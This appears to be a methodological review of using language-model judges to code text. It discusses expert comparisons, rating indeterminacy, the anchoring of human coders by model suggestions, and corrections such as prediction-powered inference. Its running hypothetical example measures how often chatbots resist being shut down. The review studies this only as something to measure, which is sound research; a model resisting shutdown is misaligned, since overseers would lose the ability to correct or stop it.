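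P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Claude Opus scored highest, at 0.351, followed by the best human coder at 0.288, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at −0.524. These scores imply that the expert would prefer Opus to the best human coder about 52% of the time, and to GPT-4o about 71% of the time. So the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between the best model and the best human coder.

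### Codes on which the expert rejected the human reading

For each code that appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues calculated how often the expert preferred the set that contained it.

| Code | Expert's support when a model applied it | Expert's support when a person applied it |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 56% | 32% |
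| Planning a unit | 79% | 0 of 3 cases |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support at several levels) | 27% | 86% |
| Writing end-of-unit assessments | 21% | 75% |
| Using multimedia in teaching | 35% | 71% |

On the first three codes in the table, the human coders had agreed fairly well for such a long codebook, with Jaccard values of 0.48 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues conclude that people can share a bias, here towards applying a code too cautiously. On scaffolding, assessments and multimedia, the expert strongly favoured the human coders' decisions. These codes depend on a teacher's unstated purpose, and the models applied them too freely.

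"Shared bias" may be too strong a term for the first group, because two coders with a Jaccard value of 0.5 share only about half of their uses of a code. Excessive caution also explains only part of the pattern. It would explain why the expert liked the models' additional uses of the language arts code, but cautious coders should be right when they do apply a code, and the expert usually rejected the coders' uses too. Perhaps the coders put the code in the wrong places, or perhaps other codes determined the expert's choice, since the expert was choosing between whole sets. The percentages are rough because the median number of comparisons per code was 18.

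On some codes, people and models agreed moderately, but the expert supported neither side's uses of the code. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that agreement can hide shared errors. That is plausible, but their support rates cover only cases where one side applied the code and the other didn't, so the rates don't directly test cases where both sides agreed.

These findings rest on one expert's choices. Nobody checked whether a second expert would have made the same ones, and Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have favoured the human coders. They claim only that agreement and expert preference can diverge.

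The expert's position may also have favoured the models a little. The human coders had settled borderline cases together during training, and the expert had not been part of those discussions. Tai and Li's work on the political credit codebook suggests that such decisions often don't make it into the written definitions. If so, the expert may have rejected some human codes for following conventions that only the coding team knew. (Two of the paper's seven authors work for Colleague AI, a company that makes an AI tool for teachers.)

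### When more than one code is defensible

The expert called both sets adequate in only 27 of the 855 comparisons. Messages may allow two readings more often than that, because a reader who finds both sets acceptable may still prefer the slightly fuller one.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an item is reasonable. Most studies make each rater pick one option (forced choice). The alternative is to ask for every option the rater considers reasonable (a response set). A response set records doubt about a single decision, whereas in a multi-code scheme several codes apply because a response does several things.

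Forced choice can make coders' labels conflict even when they read an answer in the same way. Two coders may both think that *accepts shutdown* and *resists shutdown* are defensible for the answer about the report, but one may resolve such doubts in favour of acceptance and the other in favour of resistance. Forced choice can also hide doubt. If 60% of coders choose *accepts*, they may be split into two groups that are each certain, or they may all be unsure.

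Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the distribution of response sets that careful raters would give, E describes how slips of attention change those sets, and F describes how raters turn a set into a single choice. The researcher sees only O, the distribution of forced choices, and many different combinations of θ, E and F produce the same O.

Forced choices can change a study's counts. Suppose 30% of coders choose "yes" for a response, and 30% of those who choose "no" would also have accepted "yes". The share who find "yes" acceptable is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. A study that counts a response as positive when at least half of its coders would accept "yes" should include this one, but the forced choices would leave it out.

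Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency and toxicity, to test whether this changes which judge looks best. The judges rated each item ten times in both formats. They resolved doubt very differently; for the fluency of summaries, for example, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 between models. The researchers then picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures and tested how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was.

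The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports that judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by response sets. In one example, using a forced-choice measure to pick a judge of fluency would have meant choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. That choice would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated proportion of fluent summaries.

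Those are bad cases, and in others the choice of measure made no difference. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, Cohen's kappa picked the judge that also gave the least biased estimates. The size of the effect also depends on the value of β assumed for people. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values based on what they had seen in the models. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the spread of ratings rather than the majority label, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

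A researcher can estimate the human β instead of assuming it. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, each made up of a forced choice and a response set, were enough to recover most of the benefit. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option is simpler, if the study can use one.

### How much of the error belongs to the task?

Models tend to disagree with each other on the same texts that people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues found this, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) confirmed it on four other tasks. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Khatri and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of a judge's error comes from texts that are hard for both people and models.

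They used four educational datasets with ordered labels, such as a three-level rating of how far a teacher builds on a student's sentence. Two graduate students who had not helped to create the reference labels coded a small sample from the same instructions as the models. If people depart from the reference on a share h of the items and the model on a share m, the part of the model's error assigned to the task is

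task-driven error = h / (h + m) × m

With h = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the task accounts for 0.12 and the model for the remaining 0.18.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four datasets. Nearly all of the improvement was in the model's part, while the task's part changed by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that better models can't remove ambiguity from a task, but the formula guarantees much of this pattern. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the model's part falls from 0.18 to 0.10 and the task's part only from 0.12 to 0.10. Because the formula uses only the two error rates, it would give the same split even if the people and the model had erred on completely different items.

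Their separation of near misses from larger errors is more useful. A judge that gives a 2 instead of a 3 may have set the boundary between the two scores slightly differently, while one that gives a 1 instead of a 4 has probably misunderstood the text or the concept. Adding 200 labelled examples helped the judge considerably on the teacher ratings, where people's errors were mostly near misses. Better prompts hardly helped on a dataset of tutoring moves, where people made mostly larger errors. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and codes without an order, such as *accepts* and *resists*, have no near misses in this sense.

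The method also treats the reference labels as correct. It can suggest that a task is hard, but it can't show that a particular reference label is wrong.

### Checking a judge's labels instead of coding afresh

Many projects show a person the judge's codes and ask for corrections. This seems to combine a model's speed with human judgement, and it produces high agreement. *Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, compared this approach with independent coding, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The figures are Cohen's kappa.

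| Who is compared, and on what | People coded afresh | People checked Claude's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, teachers' requests | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Two people, the AI tool's replies | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| A person and Claude, teachers' requests | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| A person and Claude, the AI tool's replies | 0.34 | 0.87 |

One explanation is that Claude helped with a hard task. Someone working through a long codebook will forget some codes, but may recognise them as correct when a model suggests them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives an example from a study that labels what texts reveal about their speakers. Human annotators missed the label *vegetarian* for the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but the model applied it.

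*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) also supports this explanation. Students who saw suggested labels agreed more with one another and were more accurate than those who didn't. They accepted around 70% of the suggestions, and the paper presents the stability of this rate as a sign that they remained critical. This is weak evidence, because the rate would also be stable if students had deferred to the suggestions to the same degree throughout.

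The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, groups of five coded 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 codes. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions and others did not.

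Without the suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the codes that GPT-4 had chosen. With them, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. GPT-4's average F1 against the workers' majority labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its codes were the same. The code for *basing decisions on data* was the rarest of the personal motivations for vaccination without suggestions, with 4 excerpts, but had 19 with them. The workers weren't faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

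A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model was 43.9% when they worked unaided and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

These experiments show that suggestions change people's labels, but not that the new labels are worse. Perhaps the unaided workers had missed 15 excerpts that really were about data. To find out, a researcher could add some deliberately wrong codes to the suggestions. People who use the suggestions as reminders should reject most of the wrong codes, while people who defer to the model will accept many of them. An expert could also compare labels made with and without suggestions, without being told which are which.

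Both explanations may be true, and both predict the 2025 study's finding that agreement between people rose most on the AI tool's replies, where independent coders had agreed least. When a task is hard, people benefit most from help but also have the least reason to trust their own judgement.

Whichever explanation is right, agreement after checking is not a fair measure of the judge's accuracy, because the judge has helped to write its own reference labels. Nor does it measure the reliability of the human coders. Everyone who sees the same suggestions has a reason to give the same answer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's codes that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. *WhoSaidIt* avoids part of the problem by revealing the model's label only after the annotator has given one. The annotator can still correct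 an oversight, and the researcher keeps a record of the independent judgement. (Parikh's adjudication also moved human labels towards the judges'.)

### Should human labels remain the standard?

Liu and colleagues argue that human coding should face the same scrutiny as model coding. They would assign 12 of their 72 codes to models, because the expert consistently preferred how the models applied them, and keep 15 for people. They build on a proposal by others in education research to treat disagreement as information rather than as a failure to reach the right answer.

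A human reference is worth keeping because a model may apply a different concept from the one people use. Schroeder and colleagues raise this possibility for a code about health education and support from community organisations. GPT-4's F1 was 0.20 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.76 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. With only the second set of labels, the study would have measured something closer to health education as GPT-4 codes it, and nobody would have noticed.

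These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they still rely on human judgment. In the blind comparison, another person had the final say instead of the coders. Guerdan and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct label, but their alternative still starts from what human raters find acceptable. Although the evidence gives good reason to doubt that a trained coder is right about any particular response, it gives no reason to let a model decide what a code means.

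It is up to the researcher to decide, for example, whether a wish to finish a report counts as a condition. After that, a disagreement is about whether a text fits a written rule, and a judge can be right when a trained coder is wrong.

If someone, even an expert, prefers the model's code to the team's, that is a reason to review the case but not enough to overturn the team's label, because the written rule may leave out some of the team's conventions. The reviewer should see the response, the codebook and both codes without knowing which code came from the model, and should be able to answer that both are acceptable or that the rule is unclear. If the rule is unclear, the case goes back to the researcher.

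## How do coding errors change a study's conclusions, and what can be done?

Suppose a researcher asks two chatbots about being shut down and collects 1,000 answers from each. Both models resist in 20% of their answers. The judge recognises 90% of the real cases for either model, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's other answers and 15% of the second's. (Perhaps the second model writes curtly, and the judge mistakes curtness for defiance.) The rates in the researcher's table will then be

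first model: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

second model: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30

The gap of 8 percentage points isn't real, but an ordinary significance test gives a p-value below 0.001. Collecting more answers would lower the p-value further, because the judge's bias would remain.

The usual check on the judge would not reveal the problem either. Compared with accurate human codes for both models together, the judge is right on 90% of the answers and kappa is 0.72, which most researchers would call substantial agreement. A sign of the problem appears only when kappa is calculated separately for each model, giving 0.82 and 0.63.

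The problem is the difference between the two false-positive rates. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10% of the other answers from both models, both rates would have been 26%, which is too high but equal. Equal error rates can't create a gap, but they do shrink real ones. In this example, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16. Unequal error rates can create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction.

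### Recovering the true rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and their standard correction works here too. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge finds, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unmarked. If q is the rate the judge reports, the corrected rate is

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

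For the first model, this gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20. For the second, it gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

The researcher has to estimate specificity for each model separately. Pooling the human labels would give a specificity of 0.90 for both models and corrected rates of 15% and 25%, widening the false gap from 8 points to 10.

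The estimates require people to code a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the judge's codes. The sample must include answers the judge didn't flag as well as those it did. It also has to be fairly large, because a hundred random answers from each model would contain about 20 real cases, or about two if the behaviour occurred in 2% of answers instead of 20%.

With 100 human labels per model, the corrected gap in the example has a margin of error of about ±11 points. The 200 human labels alone would give nearly the same margin. The correction removes the bias, but it uses the judge's 2,000 labels inefficiently. Newer methods use them more efficiently with the same number of human labels.

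### How often do real findings change?

In one survey, hand-coded and model-coded answers led to the same conclusion. For *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) asked 1,419 young Americans to explain why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party. They sorted the answers into 15 codes in four groups: willing, unwilling, dependent on the situation, and other. Two student assistants and eight models then coded answers using the same written instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the researchers, with a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the students.

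The respondents had also rated fictional dating profiles, some of which revealed the person's party. Hudde and Taflinger tested whether the coded answers predicted how people reacted to a profile from the other political side. People in the unwilling group lost a good deal of interest, those in the situational group lost some, and those in the willing group hardly reacted. The estimates were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models had coded the answers, even for models that agreed less with the researchers.

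This is good evidence that moderate agreement can be enough, but the test was easy to pass. It used only the four broad groups, so it didn't matter if the judge confused two reasons for being unwilling. The difference between willing and unwilling people was also large, so some random errors would not have hidden it. In the economic experiments, where effects varied more, switching from human to model codes changed the significance of two of the 12 results.

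Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, found larger problems. Eight models coded 3,200 answers from a study of social networks at the University of California, Berkeley, and agreed with a human consensus on 82% to 97% of decisions, depending on the category. But each answer required about six decisions. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of six decisions right, independently, it would get all six right for only 53% of answers. The best model in the study reproduced the complete human coding for fewer than 60% of answers.

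The models also assigned 67% more categories per answer than people did, especially where a category required interpretation. They agreed with people less for some demographic groups than for others, partly because the groups' answers differed in length, clarity and how typical they were. Such uneven agreement can create false differences between groups. For the best models, about 80% of demographic patterns ran in the same direction as in the human codes. Some of the rest were probably differences close to zero, which a few changed labels could reverse.

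The overall ranking of categories was more stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between human and model rankings. Human and model coding also gave similar results on concrete questions, such as why somebody had moved house. In this study, the model was more reliable at showing which themes were common than which groups mentioned them more.

### Choosing the model and the prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a researcher's choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 coding tasks with human labels from published research and made 2,361 comparisons by dividing the texts into two groups in many ways, for instance by political party or by whether a text contained a certain word. For each comparison, they tested whether a code was significantly more common in one group, first with the human labels and then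 with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

They treated the result from the human labels as the truth. The table shows how often the other labels led to a different conclusion.

| Source of the labels | Found a difference where the human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
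| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The larger models missed fewer differences than the smallest one, but they produced false differences just as often. Random labels rarely produced false differences, because random errors affect both groups equally. Much of the 26% therefore probably comes from errors that were more common in one group, as in the example of the two chatbots. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

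Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that result from choices such as the model and prompt "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends them. Someone who tried every model and prompt could have found a significant result in 94% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none, and could have reversed 68% of the real differences. Even with only the seven best models, they could have found a false difference in 70% of cases. An honest researcher can reach a wrong conclusion this way by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose results look most plausible.

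These rates probably overstate the risk for a careful study in 2026. The models are older, and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room to reason first. Many of the comparisons came from automatic keyword splits rather than from a theory. The measure is also strict, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the models produced a false difference nearly 70% of the time. Fresh human coding can change such results too, as it did for three of the 12 tests from the economic experiments.

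High accuracy didn't remove the risk of a wrong conclusion. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion in 16% of comparisons. Better prompts didn't help much on average, although a different prompt could change an individual result.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A researcher with a random sample of human labels could analyse only that sample, which would give an unbiased but imprecise result. Two related methods instead use the human sample to correct the judge's labels, keeping some of the precision of the larger set.

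Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning. It replaces each of the judge's labels with an adjusted one:

Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

Here Ŷᵢ is the judge's label for response i and Yᵢ is the human label. Rᵢ is 1 if a person coded the response and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher selects it for human coding.

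If people code a random 100 of the second chatbot's 1,000 answers, πᵢ is 0.1. An unchecked answer keeps the judge's label. If the judge marked a checked answer as resistance and the human coder did not, the adjusted label is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This isn't a meaningful code for one answer, because it also corrects for similar mistakes among the unchecked answers. The judge flagged 300 of the 1,000 answers. If it flagged 31 of the 100 checked answers and the human coders flagged 22, the adjusted labels for all 1,000 add up to 300 + 10 × (22 − 31) = 210. The estimated rate is 21%, close to the true 20%.

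The method works because Rᵢ / πᵢ equals 1 on average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. The judge's label therefore cancels out on average and the human label remains, however biased the judge is. The researcher must know πᵢ for every response, and it can never be zero. It can vary between responses, so a researcher studying a rare behaviour can send more of the flagged answers to human coders, as long as the unflagged answers also have a known chance of selection.

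Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 classification tasks and found little bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They designed it for regressions in which the code is the outcome and all the documents are available from the start. They warn that it can be sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. Like the correction in Halterman and Keith's simulation, the method can't make up for an incomplete codebook.

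Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the second method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. For a simple rate, its tuned version is

θ = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

H is the rate people find in the random sample, J_sample is the judge's rate in the same sample, and J_all is the judge's rate in all responses. With λ = 1, the second chatbot's rate is 22% + (30% − 31%) = 21%, the same as before. If people flagged 18 of 100 answers from the first chatbot and the judge flagged 20, the first chatbot's rate is 18% + (22% − 20%) = 20%, so the gap between the chatbots is now one point.

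The weight λ determines how much the judge's labels count. The software estimates λ from the data. When the judge's labels carry little information about the human ones, λ is close to 0 and the result depends almost entirely on the human sample. In large samples, the tuned version has at least as much statistical power as an analysis of the human labels alone.

*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the two methods as closely related and covers regressions as well. The researcher runs the same regression three times: with the human labels in the sample (β_sample), with the judge's labels in the sample (γ_sample), and with the judge's labels for all the responses (γ_all). In the case of one coefficient, the combined estimate is

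β = β_sample + M(γ_all − γ_sample)

where M is again a weight estimated from the data. Applied to the gap between the chatbots with M = 1, this is 4 + (8 − 11) = 1 point.

### What the judge's labels are worth after correction

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would provide the same precision without a judge:

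N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Of the N responses, n have human labels, and ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's. In the chatbot example, ρ² is about 0.67 for the first model and 0.43 for the second, so the 100 human labels for each give about the same precision as 254 and 163 human labels would without the judge. The margin of error for the gap between the models falls from 11 points to about 8, but a true gap of 5 points would still be hard to detect.

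In Arawjo's simulations, the judge became worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, where it added the equivalent of just over 50% more human labels on average. Below 0.2, it was hardly worth using. The gain also depends on the size of the study. With 30 human labels, 300 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels.

Corrected results are less often significant, which Baumann and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. In their tests, design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The uncorrected analysis appears more powerful only because it treats thousands of fallible labels as accurate. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels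 without a correction. Even 1,000 human labels left an overall error rate of about 20%, so small differences are still hard to establish by any of these methods.

### A false finding from a judge that seemed reliable

Arawjo uses real data to show how a well-run study can report a difference that doesn't exist. Trained raters had scored 860 essays by students learning English in the United States, and the average scores for the four essay topics were nearly the same (p = 0.47). Six models from different companies then scored the essays from 1 to 5, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

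The average of the judges' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). An ordinary test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. This was mainly because the judges had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

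With prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the human sample 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5.0% of the draws, as expected of a test at the 5% level when there is almost no real difference. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were so similar, so the case shows that such errors happen but doesn't show how common they are.

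A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In an artificial example, new instructions made a chatbot's feedback better by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorter. The judge favoured long answers, so its scores showed no difference. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.32). With samples this small, the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of 60 repetitions.

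In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a five-point scale, false positives were, surprisingly, most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because agreement rises as random errors become smaller, and a small but consistent bias then stands out more clearly. For yes-or-no codes, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time. Arawjo chose the biases in these simulations, so the rates are not forecasts for a particular study.

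### Corrected tests for small samples

Many studies of model behaviour have fewer than 100 responses per condition, and researchers analyse them with standard tests that the original version of prediction-powered inference didn't cover. Arawjo adapted nine of these tests and published them as free software. The rank-based tests were difficult to adapt because the correction only works on quantities that can be averaged, and a response's rank depends on all the other responses. For the rank-based Mann–Whitney test, Arawjo therefore estimates the probability that a random response from one group scores higher than a random response from the other.

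In the simulations, all nine tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5% when people labelled a random sample, even with strongly biased judges. The tests did worse when the sample wasn't random. For yes-or-no codes, Arawjo has so far validated only two of the nine, both t-tests.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. Small samples make λ hard to estimate, so the software adjusts it for that uncertainty. In a paired design, where two chatbots answer the same questions, people must code both answers to each question in the sample.

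Perfect agreement in a small sample can be misleading. If the judge matches the human coders on all 30 responses, the correction treats it as faultless. But a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still code all 30 correctly in about one of every 24 random samples. For yes-or-no codes, Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to each condition's human sample, one that the judge wrongly marks and one that it wrongly leaves unmarked. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but stops the result from looking more certain than it is.

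### Responses with no single right code

The corrections assume that every response has one right code, which a careful person can identify. For texts that allow more than one reading, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a study's result under both extremes. Let Aᵢ be 1 if a text is ambiguous under the codebook and 0 if it isn't. For a yes-or-no code, the rate θ then lies between

lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ

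upper bound = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

The lower bound is the rate if every ambiguous answer is a no, and the upper bound is the rate if every one is a yes. Suppose 100 of one chatbot's 1,000 answers are ambiguous, and 180 of the others show resistance. The rate is between 18% and 28%. If another chatbot has 60 ambiguous answers out of 1,000 and 230 that clearly show resistance, its rate is between 23% and 29%. Forcing every answer into a category might well have produced a significant difference, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell under this codebook which chatbot resists more.

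Reading every response to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using a judge. Nakamura and colleagues therefore have several models code all the texts and use their disagreement as a first guess, Âᵢ. People then review a random subset, and the guess is adjusted in the same way as labels are in design-based supervised learning:

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / Pr(Sᵢ = 1))(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 for texts in the reviewed subset and 0 for the rest. The models don't have to detect ambiguity well, because reviewing a random subset corrects their errors on average.

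The basic version assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues also describe one that relaxes this assumption. They advise reviewers to count a text as ambiguous when in doubt, since marking too many makes the range wider than it needs to be, but missing some can make it too narrow and give false confidence. If a large share of the texts is ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, and the codebook needs more work before anyone calculates a rate.

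### Checks and the errors they catch

No single check covers every kind of error, so it helps to know what each one can and can't find.

| Check | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out random sample that people code without seeing the judge's labels | Bias in the judge's counts, including cases it overlooks | Mistakes that the people and the judge share |
| Agreement for each code, and for each group in a comparison | A weak code behind a good average; error rates that differ between groups | Problems with codes too rare to appear in the sample |
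| A frozen codebook | Definitions that shift to fit the results | Gaps that were there when the researcher froze it |
| Repeated runs | Labels that change by chance | Bias that recurs in every run |
| Judges from several vendors | Errors peculiar to one company's models | Errors that all the judges make |
| Published prompts, model versions and labels | Selective reporting, and mistakes that other researchers can find by reanalysing the data | Trial runs that the researcher leaves out |

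The random human sample is the most important of these checks because it is the only one that also allows a correction. "Held out" means that nobody used the sample to write or improve the prompt. Tuning the judge on the same responses would make the correction too small. Hudde and Taflinger suggest hand-coding about 200 random responses. To compare models, the researcher should draw a random sample from each model's responses. A pooled sample can hide a difference in error rates like the one that created the false gap between the two chatbots.

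Repeated runs and extra vendors cost less than human labeling, but neither replaces human labels. For example, the false difference between essay topics appeared even when the scores were averaged across models from six vendors.

Freezing the codebook limits one way of steering the results, but the researcher can still steer them through the choice of model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting the results for every combination of model and prompt, including those that don't support the main finding. If the researcher also publishes the human labels, the judge's labels and the probability of selecting each response for human coding, anyone can recalculate the corrected result.
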